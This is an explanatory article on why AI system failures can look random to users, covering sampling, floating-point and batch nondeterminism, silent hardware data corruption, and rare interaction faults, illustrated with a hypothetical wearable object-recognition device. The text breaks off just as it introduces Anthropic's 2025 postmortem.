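# AI faults that look random to the user, and how to recognise when not to rely on the system

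## What does it mean for an AI fault to have no pattern the user can learn?

A fault in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a cause inside the system, such as a software bug or a flipped bit in memory, that can make its output wrong. A failure is the wrong output that reaches the user. People who work with an AI system for long enough often learn where it fails, and they avoid using it or double-check its output there. They cannot learn this when failures come from noise in the system or from rare combinations of conditions that the user cannot see, because a use that is about to go wrong looks just like the many that went well.

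In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) imagine EarSpeak, a wearable computer-vision system in which an AI names the objects in front of the wearer through an earpiece. (Microsoft's Seeing AI is a similar real product.) In their example, Saira, who is blind, has worn an EarSpeak for a year and uses it to find her way around. Naeem and Hauser then give the device several faults.

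An early version of EarSpeak misses every closed door and stays silent, so its users walk into them. The fault is serious but regular, so users can learn that silence doesn't mean the way is clear.

Later EarSpeak develops trouble with tables and misses one in a hundred. This is more naturally read as a rate, though if it meant every hundredth table, the fault would also be perfectly regular, and someone who counted tables could predict it. If Saira comes across ten tables a day, EarSpeak will miss one every ten days or so, and she may blame any single bruise on her own carelessness. Naeem and Hauser point out that a person who sees so few clear failures will struggle to find a dependable pattern, even if there is one.

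The remaining possibility is that EarSpeak fails because some internal component fluctuates at random, or because a complicated set of factors happens to coincide. More experience may not help Saira here. She was short of examples with the tables, but if a component is fluctuating at random, she could collect thousands of examples and still find nothing she could have noticed beforehand.

### Faults, errors and failures

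The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

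Suppose one memory cell in EarSpeak is defective. This defect is a fault, and it stays dormant until a computation uses the cell. When the program stores a number there, the number comes out wrong, which is an error. The program may overwrite the number before reading it, and then the error has no effect. But if the wrong number enters the calculation and changes the result from "table" to "desk", Saira hears the wrong word, which is a failure. She notices only the failure, and often gets no warning of it. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

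Research on how people work with AI uses "error" differently, to mean a wrong answer, as in the term "error boundary". *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that gives, for each input, whether the model's output is correct. It separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty graphics processors in language model training, describes the simplest case, a "stuck-at" fault, where one point in a circuit holds a 0 (or a 1) regardless of the incoming signal. A transient fault occurs once and disappears. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, models transient faults as single bit flips that do no lasting damage. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that causes errors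 only some of the time. *LLM-PRISM* gives the example of chips with marginal timing, which fail only at particular voltages or clock frequencies.

Avižienis and colleagues use the last term, "intermittent", more widely. They separate "solid" faults, which an engineer can trigger again at will, from "elusive" ones, which an engineer cannot systematically reproduce. They write that most of the bugs that remain in large, complex software are elusive, because it takes an intricate combination of internal state and outside requests to trigger them. They class both elusive bugs and transient physical faults as "intermittent" because the two show themselves in similar ways, so a programming mistake that has been in the code for years can look the same from outside as a stray particle that struck a second ago.

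How long a fault lasts is a poor guide to whether its failures have a pattern. A stuck bit is permanent and deterministic, but if only a few computations pass through it, and nobody outside the machine can tell which ones, the user still gets failures at seemingly arbitrary moments.

### Random in itself, or random to the user

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives reasons to be wary of calling unpatterned faults "random". People use "random" and "by chance" more or less interchangeably, but chance, in the sense most philosophers accept, is an objective feature of the process that produces an outcome. A tossed coin shows heads by chance, whereas a coin that someone sets down heads up does not. Radioactive decay and quantum measurement are the best candidates for processes with real chances.

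By that standard, a bit flip that began with a radioactive decay may well be a chance event, while a bug that occurs whenever a hidden counter reaches a certain value is not. But Saira hears the same word, "desk", in both cases, and her decision whether to walk forward depends on what she can predict. Unpredictability is relative to an observer. An event is as unpredictable as it can be for someone when nothing they can observe changes its probability. An engineer with the device's internal log may be able to foresee a failure that Saira cannot. Because some readers may hesitate to call such a failure random, the фault is better described as "unpatterned", which means that nobody can predict its failures from what the user can observe, whether or not real chance is involved.

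A small model makes this exact. Let $x$ stand for everything the user can observe about a use before the answer arrives: the place, the hour, the weather, what she wants to know, how the last few uses went. Let $z$ stand for the conditions that she cannot observe. Let $f(x,z)$ be 1 if the system fails under those conditions and 0 if it does not. There is no randomness in $f$, since the same $x$ and $z$ always give the same result. The best the user can know is the probability of failure given $x$ alone:

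$$P(\text{fail} \mid x) = \sum_z f(x,z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

For each observable situation, the sum adds up the probabilities of the hidden conditions under which the system fails.

Now suppose that EarSpeak gives a wrong name exactly when one of its components is disturbed, and that the component is disturbed in 1% of uses regardless of $x$. Then $P(\text{fail} \mid x)$ is 0.01 for every $x$. Saira could keep a diary of the room, the hour and the weather for ten years and learn only the 1% failure rate. Yet the device is deterministic, so she could predict every failure if she could see $z$.

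For this result to hold, the hidden condition must be independent of $x$ and enough to cause a failure by itself. Suppose instead that the disturbance is independent of everything Saira can observe but spoils only the recognition of tables. Her risk is then 1% with tables and zero with everything else, so she can learn that tables are the problem but can never predict which table the system will fail to recognise.

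Independence may not hold either. Suppose the component malfunctions mostly on hot days, which account for a fifth of all uses, and EarSpeak fails in 4.2% of those uses and 0.2% of the others. The overall failure rate is still 1% (0.2 × 4.2% + 0.8 × 0.2%), but the diary would now show a pattern. If Saira puts the device away on hot days, she gives up 20% of her uses and avoids 84% of the failures. With the flat 1% risk, giving up 20% of her uses avoids 20% of the failures on average, whichever ones she chooses to give up.

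The average failure rate is the same in both versions, so a test that reports only the average would rank them as equals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way researchers evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on these grounds, since two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random. The paper also calls a system that fails in expected ways preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general ranking. An EarSpeak that misses every door is more predictable than one that misnames one object in a hundred, but many people would still prefer the second. The ranking holds more firmly when the two failure rates are close, or when one unexpected failure can do great harm.

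Most real faults probably lie somewhere between a clean pattern and none. Bansal and colleagues call this middle ground a stochastic error boundary, and illustrate it with a model that advises doctors on which patients are likely to return to hospital. If the model is wrong for every young patient with low blood pressure and right for everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic, and a doctor who spots the rule can correct for it completely. If it is wrong for only 90% of those patients, the boundary is stochastic, and the doctor can know only that the model is probably wrong about any one of them. One cause they list is a "representation mismatch", in which cases that differ for the model look identical to the person, who then cannot understand why it sometimes fails. The difference the person cannot see is the hidden $z$. A completely unpatterned fault is the limiting case, in which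 no visible feature changes the probability of failure.

### Rare, subtle, systematic and provoked faults

Several other properties of faults, most obviously rarity, are easy to confuse with the lack of a pattern. A rare fault can follow an exact pattern, as when a calendar program goes wrong only on 29 February. A fault can also be frequent and have no pattern. If EarSpeak garbled a third of its words at random, it would be useless, but users would soon notice. Rarity makes any fault harder to learn because the examples come slowly. When a fault is both rare and unpatterned, the user may not even find out that it exists.

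Subtlety is about whether the user can recognise a wrong answer once it arrives. If EarSpeak announces a panda on a city street, Saira could not have predicted the mistake, but she will recognise it at once. If it calls a table a desk, another of Naeem and Hauser's examples, she probably won't notice, even if it makes that mistake every time. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of AI descriptions of products, reports a similar difficulty in earlier work, where blind and low-vision people tried a prototype that recognised cans, bags of chips and other common food items. They caught only half of its mistakes, even with successive attempts, possibly because the objects were so alike in shape and size. This result shows how hard a wrong answer can be to detect, but not whether the prototype's mistakes followed a pattern.

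Users can often learn the pattern of a systematic fault. Blind and low-vision people who use AI tools in everyday tasks learn which errors those tools tend to make, and then check for them, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). The missed doors are one such fault. But "systematic" usually describes how a fault looks to someone who knows the mechanism. Suppose EarSpeak fails on every glass table under one particular kind of lamp. The fault is systematic to its engineers, but Saira can't perceive the lamp, or the glass at a distance, so she can't work out the rule behind the failures.

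Faults that someone provokes on purpose can also look unpatterned to the user. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that open a security hole. The attacker chooses when to do this, but the computer's owner sees errors with no apparent cause. *AFarePart* lists intentional manipulation by an attacker, memory corruption and transmission noise as possible causes of a flipped bit in a network's stored parameters. Attackers can also alter a system's input instead of the system itself. Naeem and Hauser discuss road signs with changes so slight that a person would overlook them, but which cause a vision system to mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign. For the passenger, the altered sign is a hidden condition like any other. Whether a fault is deliberate matters for preventing it and for calculating the risk, because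 an attacker, unlike noise, can target the uses where a failure does the most damage.

### Deciding when not to rely

Unpatterned faults are troublesome in practice because of how people use tools they have mastered. In transparent use, a skilled user attends to the task and stops noticing the tool. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) takes this idea from Heidegger's carpenter, who attends to the work and not the hammer, and from Merleau-Ponty's blind person, who feels the world through the cane. A tool can be transparent in this sense even if the user doesn't understand how it works. Saira now uses EarSpeak this way. If asked what she is aware of, she would say that there is a door ahead, without mentioning the voice that told her.

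When an AI fault has no pattern, even an attentive user gets none of the usual advance signs of a mistake. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes those signs in people, whose mistakes we learn from experience to predict fairly well. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when they are tired or distracted, and they will often admit when they are out of their depth. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models go wrong "at seemingly random times" and sound just as confident when they do. The essay covers the models of early 2025 and gives no measurements, and Schneier and Sanders grant that some of the oddities have human parallels (people's answers in opinion polls also shift with the wording of the question).

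Naeem and Hauser conclude that a user who cannot find a pattern in the failures will struggle to recognise when not to use the technology, which creates a risk that people will come to use unreliable technology transparently. The missed doors carried less of that risk, because a wearer who often walks into doors keeps noticing the device. An EarSpeak that is right ninety-nine times in a hundred gives Saira very little reason to attend to it. She has to decide each time whether to rely on it, but she cannot tell the times when she should not from the others.

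## How does noise inside the machine change an AI's answer?

Noise that changes a language model's answer can come from software that picks words partly at random, from rounding when the computer adds numbers, or from a circuit that gives a wrong result. Developers include the random word choice on purpose, and rounding is a side effect of fast arithmetic. Only the circuit error is a fault in the everyday sense. Users can't easily tell the three apart, because any of them can make the model answer the same question differently.

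### Sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which engineers call "sampling". It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing token $i$ is

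$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose EarSpeak uses a language model to word its announcements, and only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, "table" with a score of 2 and "desk" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, Saira hears "table" 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. The temperature changes how often "desk" comes up, but "table" is always more likely. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

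The variety is useful to someone who wants ten ideas for a story, but it's a drawback for Saira, who wants to know what is in front of her. One unlucky draw can also affect the rest of the sentence, because the network computes every later token from a text that now contains "desk", and those tokens will tend to fit it.

In the model above, the random draw is part of the hidden condition $z$. The risk it creates varies by question. If the right token has a probability of 99.9%, sampling will hardly ever matter, but if two tokens are about equally likely, it will matter about half the time. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities, but they may learn from experience that some kinds of question get unstable answers, so sampling noise is often partly patterned. A poor draw is not in itself a malfunction, though a software bug can also corrupt the choice of token, as a compiler bug in the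 servers of Anthropic's Claude did in 2025.

### Rounding and the load on the server

The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. The explanation begins with how computers store numbers.

A floating-point number, the usual format for numbers with a fractional part, has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format can only hold 1250, so the last 3.4 disappears. What disappears depends on the order of the additions:

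$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is far too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$, so it is lost before the subtraction. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model's scores come from very long sums, and the results can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU), and every result was identical to the last bit. The lab argues that a common explanation for why the order changes between runs, that a GPU does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

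The lab's explanation starts with the load on the server. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, which grows when more people are using the service. The batch size affects how a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, divides up its work. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel may split a single sum between several cores and combine the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which shifts the final scores slightly. The top token usually stays the same, but if two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

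Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report a case in *BlockLock* where one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step and swapped two competing tokens. This was the smallest change possible in their experiments, which used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can only represent multiples of 0.125 in that range.

Server load doesn't explain that case, because the request was running alone. Qi and colleagues traced the variation to one software library's routine for attention (the operation that relates each token to the others), and the outputs became identical once they switched it off. So batch size isn't the only source of variation, though it may be the main one on shared servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the GPUs. It found the problem worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain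 of thought before answering, because a small rounding difference early on can send the rest of the chain in another direction.

Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this matters at temperature zero by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct outputs, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since 992 of the texts still matched at that point, most of the 80 versions must have come from near-ties later in the text, and a longer answer has more places where it can diverge.

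The server is deterministic in the narrow sense that exactly the same set of requests from all its users would produce the same answers again. But each user's answer can also depend on other people's requests, which the user can't see or control.

### Different answers and worse answers

Queens is in New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Noise can change an answer's wording without changing the facts it states, and even a change in the facts doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

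*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how load affects a model's answers on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Two models ran at temperature zero with eight problems at a time, with 64, and with all of them at once. Changing the load changed the text of Qwen3-30B's solution on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Accuracy hardly changed. From the lightest load to the heaviest, Qwen scored 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%, and Llama scored 94.69%, 94.92% and 94.62%.

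If accuracy stays level while answers change, about as many problems must go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is reassuring for someone comparing two models, but less so for someone with one problem to solve. The answer to about one problem in 40 with Qwen, and one in 80 with Llama, depended on how busy the server was.

The accuracy figures give no reason to think that users would get better answers by avoiding busy hours. Load varies with the time of day, so users can partly predict it, but neither model got steadily worse as load rose (Qwen even did slightly better), and the differences are well within the statistical uncertainty of about 1.3 points either way. A different load mainly changes which problems the model gets wrong.

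A change in the output matters more when the output is an action. Qi and colleagues tried 188 requests that required a model to call a software function, and two of the calls changed when the shape of the batch changed. They also repeated requests while varying the other requests in the batch. For one small model split across two GPUs, pairs of runs gave the same text 72.4% of the time with a batch of two, 43.6% with four and 21.8% with eight. These figures count any difference in the text, however trivial, so they are a poor measure of how often the model was wrong.

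### The cost of a fixed order

Engineers can remove this variation with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one configuration for every batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder, because it often has to split a long sum to keep the GPU busy. The lab kept the size of the pieces constant instead of their number. For example, a sum over 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

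With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. A server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. But *LLM-42* (2026) pointed out that such kernels slow down the whole batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. In its test, one such request among eleven cut the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why operators largely reserved deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

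The slowdown has shrunk since then. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, holds constant the few values that control the switching. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, whereas the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM (another serving program) take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. BlockLock keeps the ordinary kernels but gives a protected request the same position and dimensions in every batch, which added 5% to 7% to the time in vLLM.

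These guarantees hold only for one installation. The same model on another type of GPU may give a different answer. A fixed order also doesn't make the answer correct. If a near-tie goes the wrong way, a deterministic server will repeat the mistake every time someone sends that exact request. This makes the mistake easier to reproduce and investigate, but it doesn't help a user who asks only once.

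Rounding noise does clearer harm in reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts at a task and a training program then makes the successful ones more likely. The training program uses the probability the model gave each token when it produced it. If the program rounds differently from the server that ran the model, those probabilities will be slightly wrong. In one comparison by Xin and colleagues, an ordinary training program reproduced them exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. In another, on a small reasoning model, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 training steps, while a run with matching arithmetic continued to 0.843. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that a statistical correction for the mismatch could also prevent it. Differences that roughly cancel out over many separate answers can build up in training because each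 step depends on the last.

### A flipped bit

Hardware can also give a wrong result. If it reports no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. The cause may be a transient fault, such as a particle strike that flips a bit, or an intermittent defect in the chip.

The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. Float16, a common 16-bit number format, uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. If the number stored is 0.5, flipping the lowest digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which is no worse than rounding. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

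In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied how such flips affect a language model's answers. They wrote a program that flips a single bit at a chosen place and moment, and used it on three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek chat model and Google's Gemma. The 13 tasks covered reasoning, questions in many languages, mathematics and coding. The models always took the highest-scoring token, so random sampling could not change the answers. The researchers tested flips in intermediate results (computation faults) and in the models' stored weights (memory faults). They ran each question ten times for each type of fault, with the flip in a random place each time.

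Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on tasks where the model writes out a solution. The larger drop was on HumanEval, a coding test, where accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%. Even in these worst cases, only about one flip in twenty made a net difference to whether the answer was right.

The damage depended partly on when the flip happened. The multiple-choice drop of 4.25 points occurred on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with a computation fault during the first token of the answer. That token is the answer in such a test, so a flip at any later step left BoolQ accuracy unchanged. Timing also mattered in longer answers. Huang and colleagues injected faults at steps throughout the solution to one mathematics problem. Faults at most steps had little effect, but faults at two of them lowered accuracy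 by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that the tokens produced at such steps carry a number or a logical step on which the rest of the solution depends.

The fault's position in the network also mattered. These models consist of about thirty blocks in a row, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes them to the next. A fault in an early or middle block has a good chance of fading, because later blocks rescale the corrupted values and combine them with intact ones. Huang and colleagues call this self-correction. When the fault is in one of the last three or four blocks, too few blocks remain to correct it. The difference was modest. On ARC, a set of science questions, Phi scored 85.2% without a fault, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with a fault in one of its last three.

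The position of the flipped bit had a far larger effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. Of the formats tested, bfloat16 recovered worst because its exponent has eight bits instead of five, so a flip there can change a number by a much larger factor.

Some of these failures would be obvious to a user. For example, the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese in the middle of its work. But a user who got the wrong letter in a multiple-choice answer would see no such sign that something had gone wrong.

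The experiment's results are hard to apply directly to a commercial service for two reasons. First, many computers have error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, so some of the memory faults would never reach a model running on them. Two flips in the same weight can get past the correction, and Phi's average accuracy was 61.9% with two flips, compared with 64.0% with one. Error-correcting memory does not protect the calculations themselves, though checksums or generating the first token twice can catch many of those errors. Second, Huang and colleagues put a fault into every run.

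### How rare are hardware faults?

In a real data centre, almost every request finishes without a hardware fault. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate of errors from cosmic rays. This figure counts faulty devices, so it doesn't measure how often a faulty device makes an error.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports on AI chips that engineers already knew were defective and whose results they checked during thousands of training jobs. The median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,090 hours. If one chip in a thousand behaves like this, the average across the whole fleet is about one incorrect output per 1.1 million chip-hours.

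Training runs give a rough check on this estimate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about a third of the estimated rate. The two rates are fairly close, given that Meta's includes only the corruption that somebody noticed. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

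To turn this into a risk per request, suppose that an answer takes ten seconds of one chip's time. This is generous for a short answer from a small model: the Thinking Machines server above produced 1,000 of them in 26 seconds on one GPU. The risk is then

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1090\ \text{hours}} \times \frac{10}{3600}\ \text{hours} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about one request in 400 million. The Llama figure gives one in 1.2 billion. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more. A fault that spoils a whole batch would affect many requests at once, while many faults would not change the answer at all. The evidence is also thin: *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes the corruption patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored, since earlier work mostly covered ordinary processors, simpler chips or invented fault patterns.

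Still, rounding has a far larger effect than this. The server's load changed the final answer on one mathematics problem in 40 or 80. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets two different answers has almost certainly seen the effect of sampling or rounding, not a broken chip.

The risk also varies widely between chips, which the average doesn't show. Most chips produce no such errors, but for a typical defective one the same calculation gives about one bad output in 400,000 requests, and some chips are much worse. Meta says that these faults depend on the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age of the device, and that a chip may work properly for months before it starts to fail. An engineer who tests that chip under the right conditions may find a pattern, but the user doesn't know which chip produced the answer.

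### Damage that lasts beyond the fault

Rare faults are much more likely to occur during training, because thousands of chips work for weeks or months on one result. Their effects can also persist. At each step, the network makes predictions (the forward pass), and the software then works out how to change each weight to improve them (the backward pass). A wrong number in either pass can alter the weights, and every later step starts from those altered weights.

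Ma and colleagues studied this on hardware that was actually faulty. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests, and they paired each with a healthy machine running identical training. Because they had removed every other source of variation, any difference had to come from the hardware. The faults were intermittent. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly for about 450 steps before its model's weights began to diverge.

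The faults usually didn't show in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's even as the weights moved apart. As with rounding, the differences usually didn't make the model worse. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues went on to fine-tune (train further for a particular task) were about as accurate as the healthy ones, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had come in a different order.

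The one drastic exception was a reading-comprehension task, where the training loss jumped suddenly on a few of the machines. When this happened mid-training, the model recovered. On one machine it happened near the end, and the finished model got every test question wrong, while the model trained on the healthy machine got 90.8% right.

Real faults are hard to control, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected artificial ones. They corrupted calculations in the backward pass about once every 100 steps, for one to five steps at a time. They chose this unrealistically high rate as a stress test. After 10,000 steps, their smallest model had a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50, and two larger models showed similar damage. The healthy runs had reached such losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault had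 set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. They also found that a single fault lasting one step had no measurable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps, while one lasting nine steps raised it from 4.30 to 4.35.

A fault that barely changes the loss at first can do the most lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared faults in different parts of two small models. Most faults in the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training went on. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each token attends to the others, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Xia and colleagues explain that later calculations shrink the visible error, while the shifted attention continues to affect how the weights change.

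By then the original fault may be gone, but its effect remains in the weights, and every copy of the finished model has it. A mistake that comes from those weights can recur every time, so asking again won't necessarily expose it. Developers may not find the damage either. Ma and colleagues could see the weights drifting because they ran the same training on a healthy machine for comparison, which ordinary training doesn't include.

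## How do rare combinations of conditions produce faults that look random?

A fault can look random even if no part of the machine behaves randomly. Some faults, which software engineers call interaction faults, cause a failure only when several conditions hold at once. The failure happens every time they do, but the combination is rare and the user may not be able to see any of the conditions.

Suppose EarSpeak has a bug that needs four conditions: the battery is low, the wearer's phone has just changed networks, an update is downloading, and the camera is in its night setting. If each condition holds in one use out of ten, and they are independent of one another, the chance that all four hold is

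$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

If Saira hears 50 announcements a day, she will meet the bug about once every 200 days. This estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the phone downloads updates exactly when it changes networks, those two conditions count as one, and she will meet the bug every 20 days.

Saira may be able to observe one of the conditions, for example if EarSpeak beeps when the battery is low. Her risk is then 1 in 1,000 on a low battery and zero at other times, so she could avoid the bug by charging the device earlier. But she would have to work this out from the failures, and even if she recognised each one, she would need about 600 days to collect three. All three would have happened on a low battery, but they would also have other things in common by chance. If she kept a diary of twenty irrelevant yes-or-no details, each true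 half the time, about five of them would be the same in all three entries.

The company has more failures to study. If its customers together used the system ten million times a day, the same bug would cause about a thousand failures daily. Most would happen to people who had never had one before, and the company could trace the cause only if it had recorded the four conditions.

### Testing the combinations

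Developers can look for interaction faults before release. Suppose a device has 20 settings, each either on or off, which gives about a million complete configurations. To find any fault that depends on three settings, the testers need to try every on-off pattern of every group of three:

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 2^3 = 1{,}140 \times 8 = 9{,}120$$

Covering all 9,120 combinations takes far fewer than 9,120 tests, because each test fixes all 20 settings and so covers 1,140 combinations at once. Eight tests would be enough if no combination were tested twice. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated that real test sets need up to two or three times the ideal number, which here means 16 to 24 tests. In their example, 20 inputs with ten possible values each have 48,450,000 four-way combinations, which about 20,000 tests could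 cover.

This only works if real failures need few conditions, and Kuhn and colleagues' evidence suggests that most do. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have caught 97% of those flaws, and the most complicated one needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives an example of a two-condition failure, in which a device fails when altitude is set to 0 and volume is below 2.2.

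These counts may be too low. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 233 had reports without enough information to count the conditions involved, and failures that nobody could reproduce are probably over-represented among them. A low count also doesn't make a fault common or easy to spot, since two independent conditions that each hold once in a hundred uses coincide only once in 10,000. Kuhn and colleagues caution that testing combinations may work less well for software that depends on the order of events.

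### Bugs that vanish under inspection

Timing and order often make a bug hard to catch. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) divides software bugs into two kinds. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's model of the atom, makes the same operation fail every time. A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, tends to go away when someone looks for it.

In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program use the same data, and the result is wrong only if one particular part gets there first. Attaching a debugging tool slows the program slightly, which can reverse the order and make the fault disappear. Gray also lists full storage, overflowing counters and temporary hardware problems as typical triggers. These conditions may have changed by the time an engineer tries the operation again, so the fault may not recur.

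Gray worked at Tandem, a maker of computers designed to keep running when a part fails, and used its error logs to test the idea. In Tandem's print-queue software, when a process detected a fault in itself, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred on the retry.

That result probably overstates how common such bugs are. The logs contained only faults that the software detected, and the program had already been through long use, which weeds out bugs that fail every time. Later researchers use the broader term "Mandelbug", after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, for any bug whose trigger is so complicated that its failures look chaotic. Chillarege (2011) estimated in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* that about 20% to 40% of bugs are Mandelbugs. Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign that bugs in released products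 are harder to trigger than bugs in software still under development, though they had expected this because the easy ones should be gone by release.

Still, engineers have built working systems on Gray's idea. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) reports that retrying, rebooting and switching to an identical copy of the software all succeed in practice. An identical copy contains the same bug, so switching to it can help only if the failure also depends on something outside the code.

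One such condition is how long the system has been running. In February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The software converted clock time slightly inaccurately, so its predictions of a target's position got worse the longer it ran without a restart. Four days before the failure, the army had warned users about very long running times but had not told them how long was too long.

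### Claude in August and September 2025

The best-documented case in a large AI service is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes how a routing error, a fault that corrupted tokens and a compiler bug affected Claude models at overlapping times in August and early September 2025.

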